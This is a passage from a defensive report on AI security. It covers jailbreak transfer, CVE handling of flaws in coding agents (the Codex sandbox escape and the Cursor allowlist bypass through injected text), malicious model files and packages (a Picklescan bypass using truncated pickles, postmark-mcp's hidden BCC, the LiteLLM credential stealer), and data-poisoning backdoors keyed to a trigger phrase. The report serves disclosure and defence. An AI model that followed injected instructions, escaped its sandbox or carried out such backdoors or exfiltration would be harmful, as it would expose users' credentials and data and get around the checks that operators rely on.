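These studies generated new attacks for each model, so they don't show whether an old jailbreak comes back. The Gemma study provides somewhat more direct evidence because it also tested the same 400 unmodified prompts on every generation. Their success rate rose from 5.2% on Gemma 2 to 11.3% on Gemma 3, then fell to 4.6% on Gemma 4. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, but the researchers didn't measure how often. A jailbreak has returned only if the same prompt works on one version, fails on a later one and then works again, and none of these figures shows that. Keeping old jailbreaks in a test set is reasonable, but this evidence gives no grounds for assuming that any particular one will return.

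Silent updates make jailbreak transfer hard to study from outside, because a customer who gets a different result can't tell whether the model changed or the earlier result was luck. Once the provider retires a version, nobody outside can repeat the test on it. Customers can at least save the full answers, the date and the number of attempts.

Chang and colleagues identified a small model's pretraining run among 75 candidates 98% of the time, using the pattern of its answers to 50 jailbreak prompts, each sent 20 times. A sudden change in such a pattern could reveal that a provider had replaced the underlying model. Nobody has shown that this works on commercial services, where a new filter could also change the pattern.

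Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a company's own examples, can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites earlier work that found this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) describes a very small training set that looked like an ordinary attempt to reduce unnecessary refusals. After four OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families were trained on it, harmful requests succeeded 54.8% to 81.7% of the time. The researchers chose the data to have this effect, so ordinary fine-tuning may do less damage. But a company that has fine-tuned a model can't rely on tests of the original model, including reports that a known jailbreak fails on it.

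### When a report is enough, and when to test

A company should take precautions against an attack, even before testing it, if it broke a more robust model, a close relative of the company's own model, or many unrelated models. An attack that worked only on a much weaker model, or a suffix optimised for another model family, is usually less urgent. A report that an attack failed on another system is weak evidence that the company's model is safe, especially if the testers tried it only once or the other system had stronger filters.

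A company can find out whether an attack works against its combination of model version, instructions, filters and tools only by testing its own system. The test needs enough attempts, because an attack that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent attempts. Some attempts should use reworded versions of the attack, since a filter may catch only the published wording.

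## Which flaws in AI models and agents get a public advisory?

For some flaws, a company can check the version it runs against an advisory instead of testing. These advisories usually have a CVE number, and the rules for assigning these numbers determine much of what defenders hear about.

### From a report to a CVE number

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Numbering authorities, which include software makers, researchers and national response teams, decide whether a report meets the definition. The authority whose scope fits best, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If it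 declines to number a flaw that is already public, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body has to decide.

A bug in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a developer's own computer, went through these steps in September 2025. CIRCL's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), a copy of the advisory, credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with the report. GitHub, the numbering authority in this case, reserved CVE-2025-59532 on 17 September. The advisory came out on 19 September and the CVE record on 22 September.

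Codex runs the agent in a sandbox that is meant to let it write only to the folder where the user started the session. But the model's output could specify a different working folder, and Codex then treated that folder as the permitted one, so the agent could write outside the original folder.

The record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected and 0.39.0 as the version to install. It also classifies the mistake using a standard list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and gives a severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Under the rules, authorities must assign an identifying number whether or not a fix exists.

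### Coding agents and their tools

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a flaw in the allowlist that restricts which commands the agent can run without asking in Auto-Run Mode. According to the CVE Program's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), some commands built into the shell ran without being on the list. Through injected text, an attacker could use them to change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read, so that an approved command did something the user never approved. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives "git branch" as an example of such a command and points out that the allowlist helped the attacker by approving it automatically.

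The CVE Program's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a package for connecting to MCP servers. A malicious server could supply a crafted address for the login step that caused the user's computer to run a command, without anyone having to trick a model. JFrog, a software security company, found the flaw and assigned its CVE number.

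| | Cursor | Codex CLI | mcp-remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2026-22708 | CVE-2025-59532 | CVE-2025-6514 |
| What failed | Command allowlist | Sandbox boundary | Handling of a server's login address |
| Affected versions | Before 2.3 | 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 |
| Weakness class | Six classes, including command injection | Improper input validation | Operating-system command injection |
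| Severity in the CVE record | 7.2 (CVSS 4.0) | 8.6 (CVSS 4.0) | 9.6 (CVSS 3.1) |
| Numbering authority | GitHub | GitHub | JFrog |

All three flaws fit the CVE system easily because each came from a faulty check that a programmer could find and repair. The repair doesn't make the model more resistant to prompt injection, so injected text may still cause Cursor's agent to misuse a command on the allowlist.

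### Injections in hosted assistants

EchoLeak got a CVE number although Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers. The CVE rules allow this and include a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. They also forbid authorities to decide whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or artificial intelligence.

Vendors still have a lot of discretion over which flaws get a CVE. OpenAI assigns CVEs for its own products, and its policy covers flaws in software it distributes but generally not "server-side issues" (OpenAI, 2025). If ChatGPT had a flaw like EchoLeak, OpenAI would probably fix it without assigning a CVE.

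Customers of a hosted service have no version to check and nothing to install, which is a reasonable argument for that policy. But they may need to find out whether anyone took their data before the fix, and without a notice they have no reason to look. Under the CVE rules, authorities should disclose a flaw and give it a CVE number if it could do significant harm or requires others to assess their own risk. A serious leak from a hosted assistant would seem to meet both conditions.

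Assigning an identifying number is easier when a prompt injection flaw is in software that customers install. A record copied by CIRCL covers one such flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing code, and lists three ranges of affected releases. A user reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities.

### Should jailbreaks have numbers?

OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks and refers people who find them to separate safety channels. The fullest argument for excluding them is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. It proposes two tests: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to one model that a CVE would help users fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no. A jailbroken model still computes outputs from inputs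 as it was trained to. Any model that people can query freely is open to some attack of this kind, so users would learn from a CVE only that models are vulnerable to jailbreaks.

NVIDIA compares this to a database that leaks data because a web application passes it unchecked queries. The flaw is in the application, so the application gets the CVE. NVIDIA makes a partial exception for a model that someone has backdoored through its training data, because the altered weights are one identifiable file that users can replace.

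The first test is weaker than it looks because developers train models to refuse certain requests, so complying with them is arguably a failure of an intended function, even though it may not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second test is more persuasive. OpenAI appeared to block known jailbreaks in late 2023, but reworded versions often still worked, so a record marked "fixed" would have misled anyone who took it to cover the whole jailbreak family.

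Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that the lack of CVE-like identifiers for AI-specific problems slows the path from discovery to fix. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also calls for building AI vulnerability standards into programmes such as CVE. Both companies sell security products, but they have a point about names, because two teams can't easily tell that they are discussing the same jailbreak if each has its own label for it. Shared identifiers would help, and they wouldn't have to be CVEs or imply that a patch exists.

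The CVE Program's AI working group formed in August 2024, according to Zafran. CVE Board (2025) minutes from January 2025 describe a draft guidance document. By October, the group had a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get a CVE number, covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. According to that month's minutes (CVE Board, 2025), the group thought most problems arise in applications rather than models, which is close to NVIDIA's position.

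Under the general rules, getting past a detector usually doesn't count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. Rewording a prompt to get past a jailbreak filter therefore normally wouldn't count. Insecure default settings do count. CraftedSignal, a threat feed, lists CVE-2026-61439 for PraisonAI, an agent framework whose injection filter by default blocked only attacks it rated critical.

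Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because of a component they build on. If the component can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number; otherwise, one number covers them all. For language models, the result would depend on whether an application can ever use one safely. The NCSC's David C thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection but can limit the damage, so an authority could argue for either result.

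Two more recent CVE projects concern the use of AI to find flaws, though they are easy to mistake for guidance on flaws in AI. A July 2026 forum, described in notes by the CVE Program (2026), was about AI tools that find vulnerabilities, mostly in ordinary software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws their systems discover in other people's products.

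### Why n8n has 57 advisories

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, version 2.01, tracks 53 agent projects. Help Net Security reports the five code repositories with the most security advisories:

| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

A flaw is counted only if somebody finds and reports it and the maintainers publish the result, so these counts don't show that n8n, a platform for automating workflows, is the least secure of the 53 projects. If one project has 20 flaws and publishes all of them, while another has 40 and publishes five, the second will look four times as safe despite having twice as many flaws. The raw counts also don't adjust for a project's age, its number of users, how many other systems it connects to or how serious each flaw is.

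AI tools have probably widened the gap between popular and obscure projects. Some participants in the CVE Program's forum said vulnerability reports had increased at least tenfold, with many duplicates and false alarms. One speaker, Jerry Gamblin, attributed the growth of the CVE list partly to more organisations reporting flaws.

A company choosing an agent would learn more from how quickly each project fixed its flaws, and whether attackers exploited any of them, than from the number of advisories. A project with no advisories may have no way to receive reports. A high count still means more work for users, who have to check each advisory. Seven of the projects in OWASP's survey release updates at least daily, so it can be hard to keep up with which versions are affected.

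### One flaw, three severity scores

The Cursor flaw has at least three published scores. Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) gives 9.2, the CVSS 4.0 base score, which reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw and the damage they can do. The CVE record gives 7.2 because it includes an extra field recording that nobody has reported an exploit. The record also labels 7.2 a base score, but NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, a page in the US government's vulnerability database, correctly labels it a combination of base and threat metrics. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708* gives 9.8 under the older CVSS 3.1, with the attack rated as easy to carry out rather than difficult, as it is in the CVSS 4.0 scores.

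A company that patches every flaw scored above 9 within a day would either update Cursor that day or leave it for later, depending on which site it checked. The 7.2 score would also go out of date as soon as somebody published an exploit.

None of these scores includes how often an injection succeeds. The Codex record lists every CVSS 4.0 field, and none is for success rate. The closest is attack complexity, which can only be low or high, so an injection that works 5% of the time could get the same score as one that works 60% of the time.

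CVSS only partly accounts for an agent's permissions. The Cursor and Codex records both list the impact on other systems as "none". This may be true of the editor, but not of an agent that holds the password to a production database. CVSS has optional fields that let a company adjust a score to its own circumstances, but the publisher of an advisory can't fill these in because it doesn't know what each customer's agent is allowed to do.

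OWASP's proposed AI Vulnerability Scoring System would supplement CVSS with features of the agent, such as its autonomy and access to tools. This could help distinguish between deployments that share a base score. For example, suppose two companies run a version of Cursor affected by the flaw, both in Auto-Run Mode with the allowlist on. The base score is 9.2 for both. At the first, the agent holds cloud credentials, and its model follows a particular injection 10% of the time. At the second, the agent works in an isolated container with no credentials, and the model follows the injection 0.5% of the time. Over 100 independent attempts, the attacker is almost certain to succeed at least once at the first company and has about a 39% chance at the second, where there is also much less to steal.

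Extra factors would also give analysts more judgements to disagree on. At the CVE Program's forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that AI-assisted reports can inflate severity, particularly when people ask a model for a score outright. He said models may do better when they assess each CVSS attribute against defined criteria. A company can at least look up an agent's permissions, but it has to test its own system to find the agent's success rate.

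### Reporting a flaw that won't get a CVE

Someone who finds a jailbreak usually has to report it to the developer. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of vendors had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI security in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of cases and jailbreaking in 27%. These can't be shares of all vendors, because only 64% had a channel, so the share of all vendors that accept jailbreak reports must be below 27%. However, rewards for AI-related flaws were more often at the higher levels than rewards for conventional ones.

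A report to one developer also leaves the others uninformed, although attacks often transfer between models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, broader disclosure programmes, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone the flaw may affect. These measures would suit jailbreaks better than CVE records do, since the same prompt may work on several companies' models even if the models share no faulty code.

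Some security companies number flaws themselves. JFrog gave the mcp-remote flaw its own number alongside its CVE, and the Codex flaw also has a GitHub identifier, so adding up several feeds can count the same flaw more than once. Companies can also number threats that CVE leaves out. AgentGuard's *Web-based indirect prompt injection in agent browsing* (AGS-2026-0020) is based on Unit 42's findings about injections planted in web pages. It rates the threat "critical" and offers subscribers an automatic check, but it doesn't name a vulnerable product or version.

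The AgentGuard advisory also describes agents sending out users' data as an "observed" outcome. Unit 42 had little information about which of the attacks it found had succeeded. A private number makes a threat easier to refer to but doesn't mean anyone independent has checked the claim.

### What a CVE feed leaves out

A company that follows only CVE records would hear about the Cursor, Codex and mcp-remote flaws but miss most jailbreaks, many flaws that providers fix on their own servers, and new injection techniques that aren't tied to one product. It would also miss many malicious packages, because the CVE rules don't treat code written to be malicious as a vulnerability, though they allow a CVE number for a legitimate product that someone has tampered with.

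Relevant records can be hard to find. The GitLab record uses CWE-1427, the CWE class for prompt injection, but the three coding-tool records don't. According to the class's guidance, as reproduced by CIRCL, another class may suit some indirect injections and jailbreaks better. The Codex record doesn't contain the words "prompt injection", although an injection is an obvious way to make the model name the wrong folder. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to build a classifier to sort records into non-AI flaws, AI supply-chain flaws and attacks on AI itself. Companies can search more reliably by the names of the products they use than by the term "prompt injection".

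Broader feeds fill some of these gaps but include much more noise. CraftedSignal lists attacks with no CVE, such as malicious instruction files planted in a download folder for coding agents to find. It also lists risky default settings and rules for detecting jailbreak attempts. But 11 of its 52 entries on prompt injection announce the same integration between a CrowdStrike product and an NVIDIA one.

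## How are malicious models, packages and agent tools found and reported?

A component with no known vulnerabilities can still be malicious. The security company ReversingLabs' scan page for *postmark-mcp*, a package that let AI agents send email, lists no known vulnerabilities but four malware detections. Both results are correct, because the package worked as its developer intended and sent the developer a copy of its users' mail.

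If a component is flawed by mistake, its maker can usually publish a fixed version for users to install. Users have to remove a malicious component and find out what it took while it was running, because removing it does not undo the theft of a password.

Malicious components also get their own identifiers. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions &gt;=1.0.16* (2025) gives no CVE number and classifies the package under CWE-506, the weakness class for embedded malicious code. OSV, a public database of problems in open-source packages, lists the same package as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), where MAL stands for malicious.

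### Routes into a company's systems

An attacker can publish a model file that runs code when somebody loads it, or give a malicious package a name similar to a genuine one. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a June 2026 example of such a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The package, mcp-server-postgres, used the name of the official tool for connecting agents to a Postgres database, without the publisher's prefix. It ran a script when installed and sent out the computer's name.

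Attackers can also hijack a genuine project's account or release system. In May 2026, a group known as TeamPCP published version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python package of the French AI company Mistral, which had never released that version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reported the incident and told users of LiteLLM, a different package, that they were unaffected because LiteLLM doesn't use mistralai.

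A developer can publish a tool that works properly and add malicious code in a later update. Users who trusted the first version may then install the harmful one automatically.

PyPI is the main public registry for Python packages. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says most malware there arrives as new packages, often with look-alike names. About 700 to 800 new projects appear on PyPI every day, so its staff rely partly on outside researchers to scan them. Hijacked packages are less common but more dangerous, because they already have users.

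The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts supply-chain threats to AI into four groups with 22 types.

| Group | Types | Threats listed |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact and format vulnerabilities | 7 | Code that runs on loading; backdoors specific to a file format; tokenizer or template injection; hidden programs; abuse of archives or compression; altered metadata; inconsistent formats and poisoned arrays |
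| Model manipulation and tampering | 5 | Poisoned training data; altered weights; malicious adapters (small add-on sets of weights) or merged models; altered labels; manipulated snapshots or parts of a model |
| Dependency and distribution compromise | 5 | Malicious packages or tools; compromised registries; look-alike names; replaced or downgraded dependencies; compromised build systems |
| Operational and runtime threats | 5 | Code execution on loading; unauthorised system access; unauthorised network access or data theft; model extraction; evasion at run time; tampering with logs |

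The last group lists six threats, although its stated count is five. It also overlaps with the others because it mostly describes what an attacker does once a malicious component is running. For example, a model file that opens a connection to the attacker belongs in both the first and last groups. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than for counting cases by type.

### Why loading a model can run a program

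Many models are distributed as pickle files, Python's built-in format for saving an object to disk and rebuilding it later. A pickle file consists of small instructions that Python carries out in order, such as creating a list or adding a number to it. Some objects can only be rebuilt by calling a function, so pickle has an instruction for that too. By default, that instruction can call almost any function Python can find, including one that runs commands on the computer. Loading a pickle file therefore runs a program written by whoever made the file.

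That program can also alter the model itself. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a technique called Sleepy Pickle, which changes some of the model's weights as it loads or replaces the functions that process its inputs and outputs. Trail of Bits says such attacks can avoid leaving the usual indicators of compromise.

Safer formats leave out the instructions. A safetensors file, for example, contains only the weights and a description of their names, shapes and number types, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file. But weights in a safe format can still carry a backdoor learned from poisoned data, and the repository may include separate Python scripts that the user has to trust.

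Pickle remains popular because it is convenient. Hugging Face has described three options: ban pickle files, do nothing, or allow them with safeguards. It chose the third and scans files with Picklescan, which looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones and can't detect dangerous functions missing from that list.

### Two models that the scanner missed

ReversingLabs found two Hugging Face repositories containing malicious models that the site had not marked as unsafe. The models were stored in the PyTorch format, which is essentially a compressed pickle file. Loading the pickle data opened a connection that let someone at a fixed network address control the computer.

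The files probably got past Picklescan because they were compressed with 7z instead of ZIP, which PyTorch normally uses. ReversingLabs also noticed that the pickle data broke off shortly after the malicious instructions, and tested whether that alone could defeat the scanner. It made a pickle file that wrote a harmless text file to disk, and Picklescan flagged it. After the researchers inserted one invalid byte just before the end, Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function, because it checked that a file was valid before scanning it. Python still wrote the text file, because it ran the instructions in order and only then reached the invalid byte.

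ReversingLabs published the following indicators, along with the IP address 107.173.7.141:

| Hugging Face repository | SHA-1 hash of one file | SHA-1 hash of the other file |
|---|---|---|
| glockr1/ballr7 | 1733506c584dd6801accf7f58dc92a4a1285db1f | 79601f536b1b351c695507bf37236139f42201b0 |
| who-r-u0000/0000000000000000000000000000000000000 | 0dcc38fc90eca38810805bb03b9f6bb44945bbc0 | 85c898c5db096635a21a9e8b5be0a58648205b47 |

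ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, dates the discovery to February, after the report. The 24 hours don't include the time the files were available before ReversingLabs reported them.

The models probably posed little danger to ordinary users. The 7z compression that hid them from the scanner also prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, and ReversingLabs thinks they look like a test of the method. The scanner's weakness was more serious, because a later attacker could have used a broken file that PyTorch does open.

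Other malicious models are easier to recognise. Rapid7, another security company, published hashes for a 495-byte file named ws.pth, which is far too small to contain a useful language model.

The ReversingLabs case shows that scanners miss malicious files, but not how often. Measuring that would require a test set of files known to be malicious. Scanners can also flag harmless files, because Python code in a pickle file is not always malicious, according to ReversingLabs. Suppose a site hosts a million models, 100 of them malicious, and its scanner catches 95 of those but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 5,100 alarms, and fewer than one in 50 would be real. Users who see that many false warnings may start to ignore all warnings.

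### postmark-mcp

The npm package postmark-mcp was an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. It let agents send email through Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' applications. The package worked properly until version 1.0.16, when its developer added a line that put an extra address in the BCC field of each message, so the developer received a hidden copy of every email the agent sent.

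ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says the postmark-mcp package first appeared on 15 September 2025 and the malicious version on 17 September. The company Koi Security discovered it. OSV and Snyk published their entries on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. According to The Stack's *postmark mcp dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party*, the package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted its developer.

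Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads at 1,643. That figure appears to include the clean versions, and one user can download a package many times, so the number of victims is unknown.

Postmark published its own notice because the package used its name. The company had not made the package and had not yet published any MCP server on npm. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

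Postmark also says the developer "built trust over 15 versions", and Help Net Security describes the clean releases similarly. If ThaiCERT's dates are right, the developer published them all in about two days. A high version number can therefore make a package look far more established than it is, so it helps to check the release dates too.

The advisories correctly list versions from 1.0.16 onwards as malicious, but a company that relies on that range might go back to 1.0.15 and keep running code from the same developer. Postmark's advice to remove the package altogether is safer.

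### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM lets an application use models from many companies through one interface, and many agent frameworks depend on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. The malware collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets and sent them to a server whose address imitated LiteLLM's.

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner made by Aqua Security. Trend Micro reports that an intruder stole an access token from Trivy's build system in late February. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but the attackers may have obtained some of the new ones. On 19 March, TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 release tags in one of Trivy's repositories to malicious code. A tag labels a particular version, and anyone with sufficient access can move it.

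LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, and kept the password for publishing to PyPI in the same environment. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's CEO and CTO, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that they believe a compromised copy of Trivy read the password there. A message of 23 March on the oss-security mailing list had already warned that the Trivy attack was continuing and seemed to be growing. Coopersmith (2026) quoted that message in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, his report of the LiteLLM attack to the same list a day later. Any project that used Trivy in its build system could have taken the warning as a reason to replace its publishing passwords, which would have made stolen ones useless.

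According to Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys*, people noticed the litellm malware because a bug made it keep starting new processes until it crashed the machine it was running on. The company FutureSearch was the first to report it to PyPI (FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026)). FutureSearch also saw the project owner's account close the public discussion of the attack as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded it with comments, and concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the owner's accounts. A project's own pages may therefore be an unreliable source of news during a hijack.

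### Forty minutes or three hours?

Published accounts disagree about how long the LiteLLM packages were available and how many people downloaded them. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) gives one download count, from Daniel Hnyk's analysis of PyPI data. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for British health services, gives upload and quarantine times.

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
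|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| Hnyk, reported by Willison | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| NHS Digital | 2 hours 59 minutes | Not given |
| Help Net Security | 3 hours | Nearly 47,000 |

Help Net Security seems to have combined the longer period with a download count for the shorter one. PyPI is the best source because it received the reports and quarantined the packages. It got the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so LiteLLM's figure of about 40 minutes would mean PyPI quarantined the packages before anyone had reported them. The count of 119,000 downloads may overstate the number of victims, since automated build systems may download the same package repeatedly.

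Help Net Security also says that anyone who installed the update got "an autonomous attack bot named hackerbot-claw", but later in the article it describes the bot as the attacker that stole the publishing password. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP instead. PyPI and LiteLLM describe malware that steals credentials and don't mention a bot in the packages. Whoever was responsible, a user checking an affected computer would need to look for that malware rather than a bot.

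### What LiteLLM's users were told

LiteLLM told anyone who had installed or run either version to treat every password and key on the affected system as stolen and replace it. It also told them to look for litellm_init.pth, a file that came with 1.82.8. This is a Python path configuration file, not a PyTorch model. Python processes such files whenever it starts, so the malware could run even if the user never opened LiteLLM. Deleting the file doesn't protect passwords and keys that were already stolen.

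Some people installed LiteLLM unknowingly because another package depended on it. Willison reports that Hnyk's team found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious releases to be installed. LiteLLM's hosted service was unaffected, and so was its official Docker image, because the image used pinned versions.

The notice included user-written scripts to search a company's build records for the two versions. By default, they searched from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC. The packages were uploaded at 10:39, so by PyPI's account they were available until at least 13:11. A company that ran the scripts unchanged could have missed nearly half an hour of installations and concluded that it was safe.

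Titles could also mislead readers about which versions of litellm were affected. FutureSearch's title names only version 1.82.8, while Schaumann's (2026) notice to the oss-security list has the subject line *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. OSV's formal advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2*, links to the malicious lines in both versions, so readers can check the evidence.

### Would waiting a few days have helped?

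PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that stops a computer from installing any version published recently, for example in the last three days. This would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions and the malicious releases of telnyx, a telephony package that attackers hijacked three days after LiteLLM. The telnyx releases were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time were automatically fetching the newest version.

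A three-day wait would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the first public advisories appeared nine days after the malicious release. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI advises companies to exempt security updates from the wait. If everyone waits, fewer people will notice signs such as a crashing computer in the first few hours, and detection will depend more on researchers who scan new releases.

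PyPI also recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of every package an application uses. A lock file made before the attack would have kept LiteLLM at a clean version, but one made during the attack could have recorded a malicious version.

### Skills for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human supervision. Users of such agents can add skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work. A malicious skill may contain a harmful script, which a scanner might recognise, or it may contain only plain-language instructions to copy a file of passwords to a website. A tool such as Picklescan, which searches for dangerous functions, would find nothing in the second kind.

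On 9 February 2026, MITRE announced an investigation of OpenClaw incidents. Its researchers matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, mapped the order of the steps, and then looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on (Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). A defence at a chokepoint could stop a malicious skill that nobody has reported yet. But the announcement doesn't list the names, versions or dates of malicious skills, so users can't use it to check the skills they have already installed.

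### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a short piece of data that a publisher computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one bit of the file has changed. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is safe. Someone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

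Projects on PyPI can publish attestations with their releases. These are provenance records, which describe where a file came from, for example which source code and build system produced it. In March, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's build system and uploaded their packages directly to PyPI with a stolen password. If LiteLLM had already been publishing attestations, a careful user could have noticed that the new versions had none.

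LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after that attack. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to verify that a release came from the company, even if someone had stolen its publishing passwords. But on 21 October 2026, the company's own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, according to LiteLLM (2026). Attackers had compromised that system, so the signature correctly identified the file's source even though the file was malicious.

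LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later and by mid-November had switched to keyless signing, which gives the build system a certificate valid for only a few minutes. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but attackers who control the build system can still use it to sign malware.

Users also need a reliable way to get the public key. LiteLLM recommends taking it from a specific commit, a saved state of the source code that nobody can alter without changing its identifier. Getting it from a release tag is easier but less secure, because an attacker could point the tag to a different commit, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's tags.

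The same limits apply to models. A signature can show that a downloaded model is the one its publisher released. CNCF classifies the attack ReversingLabs found as one on "Trust and Signing", but the owner of glockr1/ballr7 could have signed those files. The signature would have been valid and would have warned only users who expected a different publisher.

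## How are poisoned datasets detected and tracked?

A publisher can sign a model without knowing that the training data gave it a backdoor. A malware scanner won't detect the poisoned data either, because it is only text.

Suppose the backdoor that makes the mail assistant attach confidential files came from 250 sample emails containing the phrase "amber lantern". Training adjusts the model's weights to make the next token in each sample more likely, so these emails make the model more likely to attach files after that phrase. Ordinary emails rarely contain the phrase, so they do little to weaken the association. The company's tests don't contain it either, so the assistant passes them.

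An attacker can place poisoned text at three points:

- **Pretraining data** comes largely from the public web. An attacker can publish pages and hope that a crawler collects them, and a backdoor learned here could affect every product built on the model.
- **Fine-tuning data** is smaller and comes from fewer people, so the attacker needs access to the dataset or to someone who writes examples for it.
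- **Retrieved documents** are ones that an agent looks up while it works. They don't change the model's weights. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack called PoisonedRAG, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per targeted question.

The remedy also depends on where the poisoned document entered. Deleting it from an agent's search index ends the attack immediately, but if a model has already learned from it, removing it from the training set doesn't change the model.

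### What 250 documents did

Earlier experiments measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look hard to attack, because even 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set is 260 million tokens. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

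The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, but some of the smaller models got half or double that. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in total.

A poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The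 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour and may not hold for something like getting an agent to forward contracts. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's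 filters. A filter for unreadable text would probably catch pages of random tokens.

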